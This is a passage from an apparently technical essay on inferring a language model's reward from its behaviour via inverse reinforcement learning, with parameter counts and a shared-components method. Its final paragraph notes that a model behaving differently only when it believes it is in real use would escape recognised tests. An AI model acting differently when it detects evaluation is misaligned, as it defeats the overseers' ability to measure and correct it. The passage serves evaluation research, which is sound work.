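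In the grid, if there are ten contexts with two environments in each, and every pair satisfies the rank condition, the policies supply 8,000 independent probabilities.

| Assumption | Numbers to identify | Conditions left to test it | Undetermined constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reward for all contexts | 499 | 7,501 | 1 |
| A separate reward for each context | 4,990 | 3,010 | 10 |

The remaining 3,010 conditions test whether the reward is stable within each context, and none compares contexts. The ten constants remain because the context is an exogenous variable. The observer also learns nothing about a new context until the model has acted in it.

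#### A few shared components

Tran, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Multi-Task Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, propose a compromise between one reward and many. They study many agents with different rewards in the same environment, such as commuters who care to different degrees about speed, cost and crowding. They assume that a small number k of shared components can describe all the agents' behaviour:

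θᵢ(s,a) = wᵢ₁φ₁(s,a) + … + wᵢₖφₖ(s,a)

Here θᵢ(s,a) is the log odds that agent i chooses action a in state s instead of a fixed reference action. All agents share the components φ and differ only in the weights w. No agent has to visit every state, because the observer can estimate its behaviour in unvisited states from agents with related behaviour.

The method could apply to a single language model if each context were treated as a separate agent, although Tran and colleagues don't test this. With 100 contexts on the grid, the observer has 40,000 log odds. Describing them with three components takes 1,491 free numbers, which leaves 38,509 conditions that could prove the assumption of three components wrong. A new context would need only three weights, so the observer could predict the rest of the model's behaviour there from a few well-chosen observations.

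This assumption is about behaviour, and Tran and colleagues point out that rewards with few components can produce behaviour with more components, because planning isn't linear. A model that gives a single response does no planning, so the log odds are the difference in reward divided by β, plus a term from the reference model. Shared components in the rewards therefore appear directly as shared components in the behaviour.

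Sharing components doesn't remove the ambiguity that one environment leaves about the reward. Tran and colleagues remove it by also assuming that the observer already knows a weighted average of the rewards of the actions in each state, and that this average is the same for every agent. This assumption plays the same role as the economists' reference option and has the same weakness, since the behaviour wouldn't reveal a wrong average. A second environment in each context could replace the assumption, but would require more experiments.

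The components are also ambiguous. Suppose a model's rewards in all contexts are mixtures of accuracy and brevity. Mixtures of "accurate and brief" and "accurate and long", with different weights, would describe the same rewards equally well. The data determine which rewards the components can produce together, but not which components are the model's separate motives. To name the components, an observer has to specify them in advance, as Murthy and colleagues did with honesty and kindness.

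The observed contexts have to vary enough to reveal every component. Tran and colleagues require that the agents who visit each state differ in all the ways that the components allow. If a model is told to be cautious in every context where it can delete files, the observer can't work out how it would treat the files when told to work quickly. A component that affects the model's behaviour only when it believes it is in real use wouldn't show up in tests that the model recognises, however many contexts they covered.
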